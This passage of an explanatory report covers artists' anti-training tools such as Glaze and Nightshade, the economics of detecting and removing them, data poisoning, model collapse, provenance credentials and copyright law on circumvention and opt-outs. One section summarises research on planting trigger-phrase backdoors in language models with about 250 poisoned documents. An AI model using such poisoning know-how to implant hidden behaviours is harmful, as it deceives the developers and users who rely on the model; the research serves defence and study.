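Hönig and colleagues and Foerster worry that artists will trust the tools too much. An artist who would otherwise have kept a series of paintings offline may cloak and post it, and end up worse off than without the tool. The developers say they have repeatedly warned users, on their website and by email, that Glaze isn't a permanent solution. But an artist who reads those warnings carefully still can't tell whether a cloak protects a particular painting badly. A prediction like PATINA's would help more than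 a general caution.

Nightshade's developers also argue that an artist succeeds even if a company finds the poisoned images and throws them out, because the company isn't training on the work. *Data Leverage* (2020), which examines how the public can put pressure on technology companies, had already argued that poisoned data amounts to a data strike, in which people withhold their data, if a company detects and deletes it. This argument is weaker against LightShed, which removes the perturbation as well as detecting it. A company can then keep the picture, so the outcome depends on whether cleaning costs less than the picture is worth.

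### When cleaning pays

Removal pays when v > c + F/N. Somebody copying one artist has to spread F, the cost of finding a method, over very few pictures, N. The invented figures below assume 20 pictures, a cost of $50,000 to invent a method, and an evening valued at $50 to learn a published one.

For a large scraper, the difficulty is finding the protected images. Suppose it has a billion pictures, one in a thousand of which carries a perturbation, and checking each picture costs 0.002 cents. It then spends two cents on checking for each protected picture it finds, plus a tenth of a cent to clean it. Adapting a published method to its systems costs $5,000.

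| Invented case | Protected images | Value per image | Cost per image | Share of first cost | Does cleaning pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one artist for profit, no known method | 20 | $100 | $0.10 | $2,500 | No |
| Copying one artist for profit, published method | 20 | $100 | $0.10 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Copying one artist for fun, published method | 20 | $1 | $0.10 | $2.50 | No |
| Large scraper that has to find the protected images | 1 million | $0.01 | $0.021 | $0.005 | No |
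| Large scraper that already checks for poison | 1 million | $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.005 | Yes |

Publishing a method for removing the marks makes cleaning worthwhile for someone who copies an artist for profit and could never have afforded to invent one. Someone copying for fun still won't bother, which is the deterrence Glaze's defenders have in mind. But that deterrence depends on how much effort cleaning takes. If a general image program the copier already uses cuts the setup cost from $50 to $5, the setup cost per picture falls to 25 cents, and cleaning becomes worthwhile for a picture the copier values at $1.

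Scrapers have no reason to look for cloaked pictures, which are too rare and individually worth too little to justify the effort. The cloaked pictures are then used for training along with everything else, but a single artist's cloaks make little difference to a base model. When Nightshade's developers tried using Glaze to poison a base model, they needed about 800 images for each concept, roughly as many as when they used images with false captions.

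Poisoned pictures give a scraper a reason to check for protected ones. If retraining a spoiled model would cost $1 million, spending $20,000 to check a billion pictures is clearly worthwhile. Once the scraper has found the protected pictures, it can clean them for a tenth of a cent each, which is less than they are worth. A successful poison may therefore lead scrapers to run the detection that makes both poisons and cloaks cheap to remove. Deleting the pictures would cost even less than cleaning them, but the scraper would lose their value, so whether it respects the artist's wish would depend on its own policy or on the law.

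## Effects on the integrity of training data

An AI developer who downloads a billion pictures can inspect only a tiny fraction of them, so training-data integrity depends on automatic checks. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, adopts a definition of data integrity that requires data to come from a trustworthy source and arrive without unexpected changes.

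Dataset builders can detect later changes to a picture by recording its hash when they collect it. This check does not catch a picture that an artist treated with Nightshade before posting, because the builder has exactly the file the artist posted. If the picture shows a dog, the builder wrongly expects a model to learn about dogs from it.

Locks leave the training data accurate but may make it less representative. Builders of training sets can check credentials and watermarks. The damage from perturbations depends on how many altered pictures enter the set and what the alterations are meant to do.

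### How much altered data is enough

The largest experiment on how many poisoned samples an attack needs used text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data.

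With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about one part in 620,000 of their training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

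The result held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But it covers only a few simple behaviours, and they did not test whether a backdoor from the main training stage survives later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report took the study as evidence against the common belief that bigger datasets dilute poisoned data.

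Nightshade, by contrast, needed about 2% as many poisoned pictures of a subject as clean ones. This is probably because a trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so training on that text doesn't weaken the backdoor, whereas every ordinary picture of a dog counteracts a poisoned one. The 250-document figure for text backdoors is therefore a poor guide to how many artists would have to use Nightshade.

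The attacker's aim may matter more than the difference between text and images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports attacks that poisoned the captions used to train models to match pictures with text. When the aim was to make a model misjudge one particular picture, success levelled off at 35 poisoned samples, though a noisier dataset required more. These models do not generate pictures, but the result suggests that narrow attacks on image systems can also succeed with few poisoned samples.

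Damage to a model's general quality seems to depend on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained text models on data with different amounts of random corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The results roughly fitted a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative loss of quality, ε is the poisoned share and C is a constant. Halder and colleagues proved that if the loss changes smoothly with the poisoned share, the exponent a should normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. Their explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful information, so a training method that limits the influence of extreme examples to contain the poison also loses some of the information in the rare clean ones.

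Halder and colleagues solved a simplified version exactly, using a form of linear regression. In it, the damage scales with the poisoned share raised to an exponent that depends on q, a number that is smaller when extreme examples are more common. The exponent is q/(q+2) if the model's size grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q if data is far more plentiful. With q = 4, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage to about a twentieth in the first case and a thousandth in the second. They present the link to language models as a hypothesis, but the result still suggests that a small share of altered pictures is unlikely to spoil everything a large model does.

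### No known harm to a released model

There appears to be no published case of perturbed images harming a company's deployed model. Shan and colleagues poisoned only models they had trained or updated themselves.

In those experiments, after a model had trained on 25 poisoned images, raters judged only 40% of the pictures that still showed the right subject to be usable. When a model trained on 500 poisoned images and then on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. But the published models in these tests had originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images. If the 2% rule holds at that scale, poisoning one concept from the start would take nearly 20,000 pictures.

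A company could also find the problem in testing, return to an older version and say nothing. Outsiders have little information with which to detect this. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI said it had used LAION's datasets for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the data behind a 2024 version only as varied, "including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that no harm has occurred, and no evidence that perturbations work outside the laboratory.

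### Side effects on honest users

The 2% rule implies that Nightshade is most dangerous to small developers. The model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch had about 2,260 clean images for each concept, so about 45 poisoned images would be enough to corrupt a concept. Training took eight days on a single graphics processor, which a university laboratory can afford. Nightshade could therefore do more harm to a laboratory that collects pictures from the web for research than to the companies the artists want to deter, and the laboratory has less money for detection.

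A perturbation also affects people who have permission. An artist who licenses a portfolio for training can send clean originals, but a licensee who downloads the public copies gets altered ones and may not know it. The same is true of an archive that saves an artist's website after the originals are gone.

The picture-describing software that many blind people rely on still seems to work on poisoned images. When Shan and colleagues tried a captioning program as a defence, it often still named the right subject of a poisoned picture, or something related. Martin and colleagues also describe Nightshade images as recognisable to people and to standard classifiers. This evidence is indirect, since neither team tested assistive software with blind users. Assistive software that shared its feature extractor with an image generator might do worse.

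The cruder attack that Nightshade improved on pairs images with false captions. It would do more harm than Nightshade, whose captions are true, because screen readers read image descriptions aloud. Shan and colleagues thought that false descriptions would not normally affect viewers, because browsers display them only when an image fails to load, but that search engines might index the page wrongly.

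### Model collapse

AI-made pictures can lower the integrity of a training set without anyone intending harm. Model collapse is a decline in generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the data in each round of training as a mixture:

training data = (1 − λ) × human-made data + λ × model-made data

Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a rare style, and a perfect model generates 1,000 pictures to train its successor. The chance that none of them shows the style is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the successor trains only on these pictures (λ = 1), it may have no examples of the style, in which case it can't pass the style on to later models. If the builder keeps the original pictures in the training set, the style stays in the data.

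Experiments on image models support this. According to *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), models that trained only on their predecessors' output degenerated, while a good starting model and enough real pictures in each round kept the process stable. In another experiment, researchers replaced part of a standard photograph collection with generated pictures. A model trained on the mixture produced more realistic images but captured much less of the variety in the real ones.

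Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real models. Xie and Hu write that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that "collapse" covers too many things. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from catastrophic failure to any loss compared with real data. Many of the most alarming results also assume that developers discard all their earlier data after each round, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic.

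Part of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. The 0.1% result concerns whether extra data keeps helping, and a model can stop improving without getting worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. But a builder who filters out AI-made pictures is left with less data, so the practical choice is between a large mixed set and a smaller, cleaner one. The mixed set may still produce the better model.

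In mid-2026, *Dream machine* called the evidence from recently released models "mixed" and noted that most companies had not disclosed how much synthetic content they filter out. Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that models are unlikely to fail suddenly and across the board while builders keep their old data, but they warn that losing rare real data could hurt marginalised groups most. Synthetic data isn't always contamination, since Stability AI included some deliberately, but it lowers the integrity of training data when the builder doesn't know it is there.

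### Credentials as a filter

Xie and Hu list watermark filters among the remedies for model collapse. In January 2025 guidance on C2PA's Content Credentials, the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts encouraged creators to label AI-made media, partly so that model developers could keep it out of training sets. The agencies added that a missing credential should not by itself make a picture less trustworthy.

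Someone building a training set could discard every picture with an AI mark, or keep only pictures with a camera's credential. The invented figures below show what each filter would do to a million pictures. The AI marks on human-made work come from small AI edits and copied watermarks. The 300 camera credentials on AI-made pictures are forgeries.

| Invented case | Collected | With an AI mark | With a camera credential |
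|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from richer countries | 400,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Photographs from poorer countries | 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Drawings and paintings | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI-made pictures | 300,000 | 120,000 | 300 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 127,000 | 22,300 |

Discarding the marked pictures leaves 873,000, of which 180,000 are AI-made. The AI-made share falls only from 30% to 21%, because most AI-made pictures in the example have lost their marks or never had any. If 80% of them had marks instead of 40%, the share would fall to 8%.

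Keeping only camera-signed pictures reduces the AI-made share to 1.3%, but it also removes 97% of the human-made pictures. All the drawings are lost, and poorer countries' share of the photographs falls from a third to one in eleven. The filter would therefore cause the same loss of rare real data that people fear from model collapse. It is also sensitive to forgery. If a class break let forgers sign 6,000 AI-made pictures instead of 300, the AI-made share would return to 21%, in a set of only 28,000 pictures.

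A small trusted set is also easier to attack. If an object appears in one picture in 1,000, only about 22 of the genuine signed photographs would show it, so a few dozen forgeries could outnumber them. Neither filter would catch a perturbed picture, because an editing program can give it a valid credential.

Credentials are therefore more useful to a dataset builder as one piece of information than as a requirement for inclusion. The builder can give signed pictures more weight, or use them to estimate how much of the rest is synthetic, without discarding everything unsigned.

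### What the agencies advise against poison

The NSA's 2025 guidance recommends credentials for tracking where media comes from, but relies mainly on simpler measures. Large image datasets are often lists of links, so the image behind a link can change after the curator has checked it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* estimates that an attacker could exploit this to poison 0.01% of a list of 400 million images, or 40,000 images, for about $60. The NSA wants curators to publish a hash of every image and builders to discard any download that doesn't match.

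If an artist replaces the pictures on a portfolio site with Nightshade versions, the new files will fail the hash check, just as a fraudster's would, and the dataset builder will drop them. This keeps the artist's work out of that download but doesn't poison the dataset.

Pages collected directly from the web have no curator's hash. The NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, since an attacker would have to alter all of those sites. This rule favours widely copied pictures over an unknown artist's new work, which may appear on only one site. The agency also advises organisations that cannot check web data properly not to use it for now.

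Another recommendation is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. That should work against Nightshade, but the experiments Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that it would not stop a backdoor. NCSC-NZ's joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026), treats training data as one part of a supply chain that also includes models, software and hardware. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* lists bias, poisoning and leaks of private data among the risks the guidance covers. The NSA concedes that it can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data.

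### Requests not to train

Artists can also ask AI developers not to train on their work. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) divides these opt-out signals into those that cover a website and those that travel inside a file. The best-known website signal is robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site each crawler may visit. It takes minutes to set up and covers every picture on the site, but it doesn't cover copies that fans post elsewhere.

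The IPTC metadata standard has a field for refusing "data mining", which covers every kind of AI use. Content Credentials allow finer choices, such as permitting a program to analyse a picture but not to train a generator on it. Since version 2 of the C2PA standard, these choices have been part of a community extension called CAWG instead of the core specification. The signature in Content Credentials shows that nobody has altered the request, but many platforms remove both along with the rest of the metadata.

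Camera provenance data and anti-training marks fail as copy protection does once an unprotected copy of a film leaks. A trainer who honours every signal can still collect a picture from a single copy that has lost its signal.

Dataset builders could recover creators' wishes by looking up each picture's fingerprint in a registry, much as a manifest store recovers lost credentials. Balan and colleagues criticise one fingerprinting method, now part of an international standard, that produces 64-bit fingerprints. By their formula, 1 − e^(−n²/2⁶⁵), there is about an even chance that at least two of 5 billion pictures share a fingerprint. One accidental match in 5 billion would hardly matter. The more serious fault is that the method can't distinguish pictures that differ only slightly, so a builder might drop a freely licensed picture because it resembles a restricted one.

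There is little evidence on compliance. In 2023 Shan and colleagues wrote that larger companies had promised to respect robots.txt, while smaller ones had no incentive to. A site's owner can see in the server logs when a crawler that gives its real name visits a forbidden page, but can't identify a crawler that hides its name or see what happens to a picture after it is collected. Shan and colleagues concluded that nobody outside a company could reliably verify whether it had obeyed, and secrecy about training data has since made verification harder.

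### Honest and dishonest trainers

An opt-out signal conveys a creator's request, a credential provides information about a work, and a perturbation makes the work harder to train on. Each gives trainers who want to respect creators a different reason to act than it gives trainers who don't.

| Mark | An honest trainer has reason to | A dishonest trainer has reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out signal | Skip the picture, if the signal is still attached | Ignore the signal, or collect a copy without it |
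| Credential | Record the source, and find AI-made pictures | Seek out signed pictures, because they are probably human-made |
| Perturbation | Detect it and drop the picture | Detect it, clean the picture and keep it |

If AI developers want to avoid training on synthetic data, a camera's signature helps them identify real photographs to collect. A creator who signs a photograph and attaches a request not to train on it therefore makes it more attractive to developers who use the signature and ignore the request.

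Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as the missing penalty for ignoring opt-out requests. Suppose a company could take a million opted-out pictures worth a cent each, or $10,000, and retraining a spoiled model would cost $1 million. Taking the pictures would be unprofitable if the chance of having to retrain were above 1%. But with the costs assumed earlier for a large scraper, the company could adapt a published cleaning method for $5,000, check the million pictures for $20 and clean all of them for $1,000. It would still gain almost $4,000, while a competitor that honored the requests would give up the full $10,000. Poisoning deters scraping only while detection is unreliable, and LightShed reported near-perfect detection in 2025. Once poison can be reliably detected, the reason to comply has to come mostly from reputation or the law.

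Artists can reduce the harm Nightshade does to honest trainers by combining it with an opt-out, so that trainers who respect the opt-out never download the poisoned images. This works on the artist's own site, but when somebody reposts an image, the platform may remove the opt-out, while the perturbation is built to survive resizing and compression. An honest trainer who finds the repost may then download the poisoned image without knowing that the artist opted out.

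## Laws against removing marks and laws requiring them

A company that could cheaply clean perturbed pictures or ignore an opt-out may hesitate if doing so is illegal. Anti-circumvention laws forbid breaking the lock on a work, and rights-information laws forbid removing details such as the author's name from a copy. Lawmakers wrote both around 2000 with films and music in mind. They wrote marking laws, which require companies to add marks or leave them in place, in response to AI-made pictures. The main marking laws take effect between 2026 and 2028.

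### What the older laws forbid

In the United States, both older bans are part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 distinguishes access controls, which keep people from opening a work, from copy controls, which let them open it but restrict copying. The Southern District of New York's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026), a ruling about the AI music generator Udio, explains the difference. Section 1201 forbids getting past an access control without the copyright owner's authority. It doesn't forbid getting past a copy control, although the copying that follows may infringe copyright. It also forbids supplying tools for either purpose.

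A lock counts as an access control if people ordinarily have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A DVD's encryption qualifies because the player needs a key. Breaking such a lock can be illegal even when copying the work is legal. A teacher who decrypts a DVD to show a class ten seconds of the film is probably making fair use of it, but still needs an exemption to decrypt the disc.

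Article 6 of the EU's 2001 InfoSoc Directive requires member states to outlaw the circumvention of any effective technology that normally prevents or restricts acts the rightsholder hasn't authorised. The ban covers people who know, or have reason to know, that they are circumventing it.

Section 1202 of the DMCA protects copyright management information, which often includes a work's title, its author's name and the terms for using it, according to Authors Alliance's *Copyright Management Information, 1202(b), and AI* (2024). To win a removal claim, the owner has to show that somebody intentionally removed or altered the information without permission, and knew or had reason to know that this would help to cause or hide an infringement. Somebody who distributes copies is also liable if they know the information is missing and have the same reason to expect infringement. The section also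 bans knowingly supplying false information to help an infringement. Article 7 of the InfoSoc Directive contains similar rules.

US courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of section 1202. At the minimum rate, stripping the information from a million pictures would cost $2.5 billion. *Section 1202(b) and AI* (Crusey, 2025) describes a recent rise in section 1202 claims against AI developers, which the size of these awards may help explain. Plaintiffs had seldom used the section before.

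### Three early cases

In 2000 the film studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600* for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The trial judge ordered the magazine to take it down and rejected the argument that CSS was too weak to count as an effective lock. In 2001 an appeal court upheld the order, which also covered links to other sites that offered the program. The court accepted that code is speech, but held that the law regulated what the program did, not what it expressed. By then copies had spread worldwide. In Norway, courts acquitted DeCSS's co-author Jon Lech Johansen twice in 2003, partly because he had bought the discs he decrypted.

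The record industry used the same law against the researchers who had defeated the SDMI watermarks. In April 2001 an industry lawyer wrote to them that publishing their paper could expose them to legal action, and they withdrew it from a workshop. The industry then said it had never intended to sue. The researchers asked a court to confirm their right to publish, and presented the paper at another conference that August. The judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a threat of a lawsuit, so no court decided whether an academic paper could count as a circumvention tool.

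The most severe case involved ElcomSoft, the Russian company that later forged signatures from Canon and Nikon cameras. In July 2001 the FBI arrested its programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas, where he had given a talk on the weaknesses of Adobe's e-book protection. ElcomSoft sold a program, legal in Russia, that removed the protection. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

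### Companies, researchers and pirates

Seltzer argues in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* that anti-circumvention law constrains companies and public development but does little to restrain pirates. People have broken the widely used locks fairly quickly, and attempts to suppress a leaked key or program have often led others to spread it more enthusiastically.

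The rule for when removal pays, v > c + F/N, helps explain this, because the risk of a penalty is one more cost. Suppose selling a copying tool could lead to a $10 million judgment. A company with an office and a bank account might have a 50% chance of losing in court, so it should count the risk as a $5 million cost. An anonymous cracker with a one in a thousand chance of being found should count it as $10,000, and a cracker who works for reputation may ignore it.

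Two US cases fit this pattern. In 2004, courts ruled against 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs. In 2017, they ruled against VidAngel, which decrypted films so that families could stream them without offensive scenes. Both were businesses that operated openly and were easy to sue, but people who wanted free films could still find pirated copies.

Rightsholders reply that the law was never meant to stop the most determined attackers. The D.C. Circuit (2024) described the law's purpose as protecting works online from piracy and unauthorised access. The bodies that license the DVD and Blu-ray locks filed a brief in that case supporting the government's defence of the law. Without a ban on tools, electronics shops could have sold machines that easily copied any disc, and many customers who would never look for a pirate site might have bought such a machine. After the HDCP master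 key leaked, a copying device still needed a specially made chip, and manufacturers are easy to sue.

The ban therefore seems to have worked against products but not against files. For films, the failure against files matters more, because one decrypted copy can supply everybody. The effect on research is harder to measure, because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. The SDMI letter and Sklyarov's arrest frightened people, but there have been few such cases since.

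Since 2000 the Librarian of Congress has considered exemptions every three years, most recently in 2024. The Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* describes this as an extra round of permission for activities that fair use would allow without the lock. Exemptions cover only the act of circumvention. Seltzer cites a 2010 exemption that let people unlock their smartphones to install other software. It didn't let anyone supply the tool, and most owners can't write one themselves.

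Criticism of the European rules is similar. *After CDSMD why copyright TPMs remain harmful to the knowledge ecosystem* (Erickson, 2026) cites a comparison of locks to environmental pollution, based on the fact that the locks' effects continue after they stop being useful to the rightsholder. A game that stops working when Denuvo's servers close would be an example.

### Locks and AI training data

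Copyright owners now use section 1201 to sue companies that collect training data. Most rulings so far decide only whether the plaintiff's account, if true, amounts to a breach of the law, so a plaintiff who wins at this stage can still lose the case.

The weakest claims concern robots.txt files. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored its file. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). A crawler needs no key or process to reach the page. Stein added that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention, which requires an act such as decrypting a work. He distinguished a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file had blocked access because an internet archive used it to decide which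 saved pages people could see.

Claims involving YouTube have done better. YouTube lets anyone watch its videos but uses a rolling cipher to prevent unauthorised downloads. In January 2026 a magistrate judge in California let a claim proceed over clips taken for reaction videos, as Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reported. The record companies' claim that Udio had copied songs from YouTube to train its models passed the same stage in April. In October MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported that a judge had let a similar suit proceed against Apple, which had allegedly used YouTube videos to train a video generator. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reported the same outcome for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A New York judge also refused to dismiss a case against the video company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway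 AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

All these cases depend on whether the cipher controls access or only copying. If it only controls copying, a company that gets past it doesn't violate section 1201, although it may still infringe copyright. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites a 2017 ruling that the ban on circumvention should not cover technology that lets people see a work but restricts copying. The record companies point to the DVD cases, in which courts found a violation even though buyers could lawfully watch the film on a licensed player. The judge in the Udio case wanted more facts about how the cipher works before deciding the question.

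An appeal involving Yout, a site that downloads YouTube videos for its users, could settle the point for New York's federal courts. Yout says that nothing restricts access to the videos because anyone with a browser can open them, while the record industry answers that a right to watch a stream isn't a right to download the file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). The appeal was pending in April 2026.

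Other cases concern systems that try to tell people from programs. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google, which guards its search results with a bot-detection system called SearchGuard. Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity for allegedly getting past SearchGuard. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court accepted that SearchGuard could be an access control even though people can read the same results freely. It compared the system to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents. The court also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented the system, because Perplexity ran the searches.

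Google's own suit against SerpApi did worse. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed it but left Google free to try again. Loeb & Loeb explain that Google had said too little about its licences with copyright owners, whereas Reddit described specific restrictions and a duty to prevent unauthorised access. An artist who wants legal protection from crawlers would therefore do better with a site that checks for bots and has terms authorising the check than with a robots.txt file alone.

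Such protection also affects people with good reasons to collect data. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) describes work with academic researchers to obtain exemptions for text and data mining. Without an exemption, a university that bypassed an access control could be breaking the law even if its analysis was fair use.

### Perturbations as locks

No court appears to have ruled on whether Glaze or Nightshade is a technological lock. An artist could borrow the reasoning in the Reddit case, since a cloak also treats people and machines differently. But SearchGuard withholds the page until the visitor passes a test, whereas anyone can open a cloaked picture in full without a key. A cloak is therefore a poor fit for the American definition of an access control.

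A cloak might be a copy control, which the DMCA defines as a measure that limits the exercise of a copyright owner's rights. A cloak doesn't prevent copying, but it makes the copy worse for some uses. The artist would have to persuade a court that those uses are among the owner's rights. That is difficult for Glaze, because copyright doesn't protect a style as such, and the courts are still deciding when training on a picture infringes.

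Even a victory on this point might not help. Section 1201 bans tools for getting past copy controls but not the act itself, so a company that purified a million pictures with software it had written for its own use would not violate the section, while a researcher who published a purification program might. The ban covers tools that are primarily designed or marketed for circumvention, or that have little other commercial purpose. A general image editor that also removes cloaks would probably fall outside it. The law would then restrain people who reveal a cloak's weakness more than companies that exploit it.

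European law looks more favourable to artists. The InfoSoc Directive's examples of protection include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work", which could describe a perturbation. But the Directive protects only measures that achieve their objective, and a developer could argue that a cloak removed by ordinary software does not. A Finnish court accepted a similar argument about the DVD lock in 2007, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year, so a lock can keep its legal protection after it has been broken.

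### Content Credentials as copyright information

Whether section 1202 protects a Content Credential depends on what the manifest contains. A photographer's name, a copyright notice or a statement forbidding AI training is probably copyright management information. The manifest from a Pixel phone records the kind of device, the time and the edits, and Google designed it so that nobody could identify the photographer. That protects a witness who needs anonymity but gives the photographer a weaker claim if somebody strips the manifest. The legal definition of copyright management information also includes numbers and links that refer to it, so a watermark that leads to a stored manifest could qualify if the manifest names the author.

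The knowledge requirement protects most platforms. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued CoreLogic because its software for estate agents removed the metadata from the photographers' pictures. They lost on appeal because they could not show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that this would help anyone infringe. A social network that discards manifests while resizing uploads could make the same defence.

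Section 1202 is an even weaker defence against deception. The US does not grant copyright in a picture made entirely by AI, so stripping the AI label from one does not hide an infringement. Forging a camera signature on a fake picture of a massacre also infringes no copyright, and the section bans false information only when the person supplying it means to help an infringement.

AI developers may also remove copyright information while building a training set. *The Paper Trail*, by Bulger, Gonzalez Thomas and colleagues, records a panel at which Nicolas Gonzalez Thomas, whose company manages music rights for AI training, said that metadata is lost when models are trained on large datasets. He thought developers could very easily argue that having to trace it would slow their work.

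Courts have separated this removal from a model's failure to credit its sources. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), programmers complained that the coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the licence and author's name. The court accepted that they faced a substantial risk of injury and so could sue. But it held that Copilot had removed nothing, because it creates new works that never contained that information. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes section 1202 as requiring that the information be copied along with the work, but the court read the section more narrowly.

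Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. The victory is limited because the court did not decide whether the companies removed the information when they copied the code for training. The programmers had argued that this happened, but the court refused to consider the argument because they had not properly preserved it.

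That argument matters most to artists, since an image generator seldom reproduces a whole picture. It has survived in New York, where Stein let Ziff Davis pursue its claim that OpenAI intentionally removed copyright information from articles while building its datasets. He also allowed a distribution claim over a sample of training data that OpenAI had published under a licence letting anyone copy and sell its contents. The sample allegedly contained hundreds of complete Ziff Davis articles without their copyright information.

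Other plaintiffs have struggled. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reported that a California judge had dismissed an artist's claim that Meta removed such information from training images, though the artist could amend it. Lower courts also disagree about whether removing the information causes enough injury for someone to sue. *US appeals court considers link between stripping, copying in AI training* (Whitford, 2026) reported that appeal judges hearing news outlets' case against OpenAI in March seemed to prefer a narrower theory of harm that would avoid the question. A photographer whose credentials are removed during preprocessing therefore has an arguable but uncertain case in the US.

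### Opt-outs and the EU code of practice

An opt-out has more legal force in Europe. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved this right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural institutions a separate permission that an opt-out cannot override.

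The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) points out that the directive leaves the meaning of "machine-readable" unclear, since mining software can read almost anything on a website. Under the directive's preamble, rightsholders should be able to apply measures to ensure that others respect their reservations. An artist could cite this to defend a perturbation, though it doesn't clearly cover one meant to damage somebody else's model.

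The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B dataset, for downloading one of his pictures from an agency's site whose terms forbade automated collection. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception but suggested that a prohibition in ordinary language might be machine-readable. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025 and found that the agency's wording had not been machine-readable when LAION made the copy in 2021. Software now reads ordinary sentences much better, so the same wording might count as machine-readable today.

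Bersh (2024), in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, argues that the system reverses copyright's usual rule, because the Berne Convention protects authors automatically and does not let countries make protection depend on a formality. Scharrenberg and Sun (2025) are more concerned with practical problems, including fragmented opt-outs, vague disclosure duties and ambiguous rules on lawful access.

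The EU's AI Act gives opt-outs some support. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs, and publish a summary of their training data. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, to respect other widely adopted opt-out signals, including metadata attached to a work, and not to bypass effective technological measures such as paywalls. A training opt-out recorded in a Content Credential could qualify as such a signal if enough rightsholders adopt it.

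OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. Ignoring robots.txt can therefore break the law in Europe, even though it circumvents nothing. But Ziff Davis's claim failed in New York. Enforcement still depends on finding out what a company collected, and an artist can't learn from a summary of the training data whether the data includes a particular picture.

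### Duties to add and keep marks

California has gone furthest in requiring marks. SB 942, signed in September 2024, originally applied only to companies that offer AI generators. AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed it by seven months and added duties for platforms and device makers.

| Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
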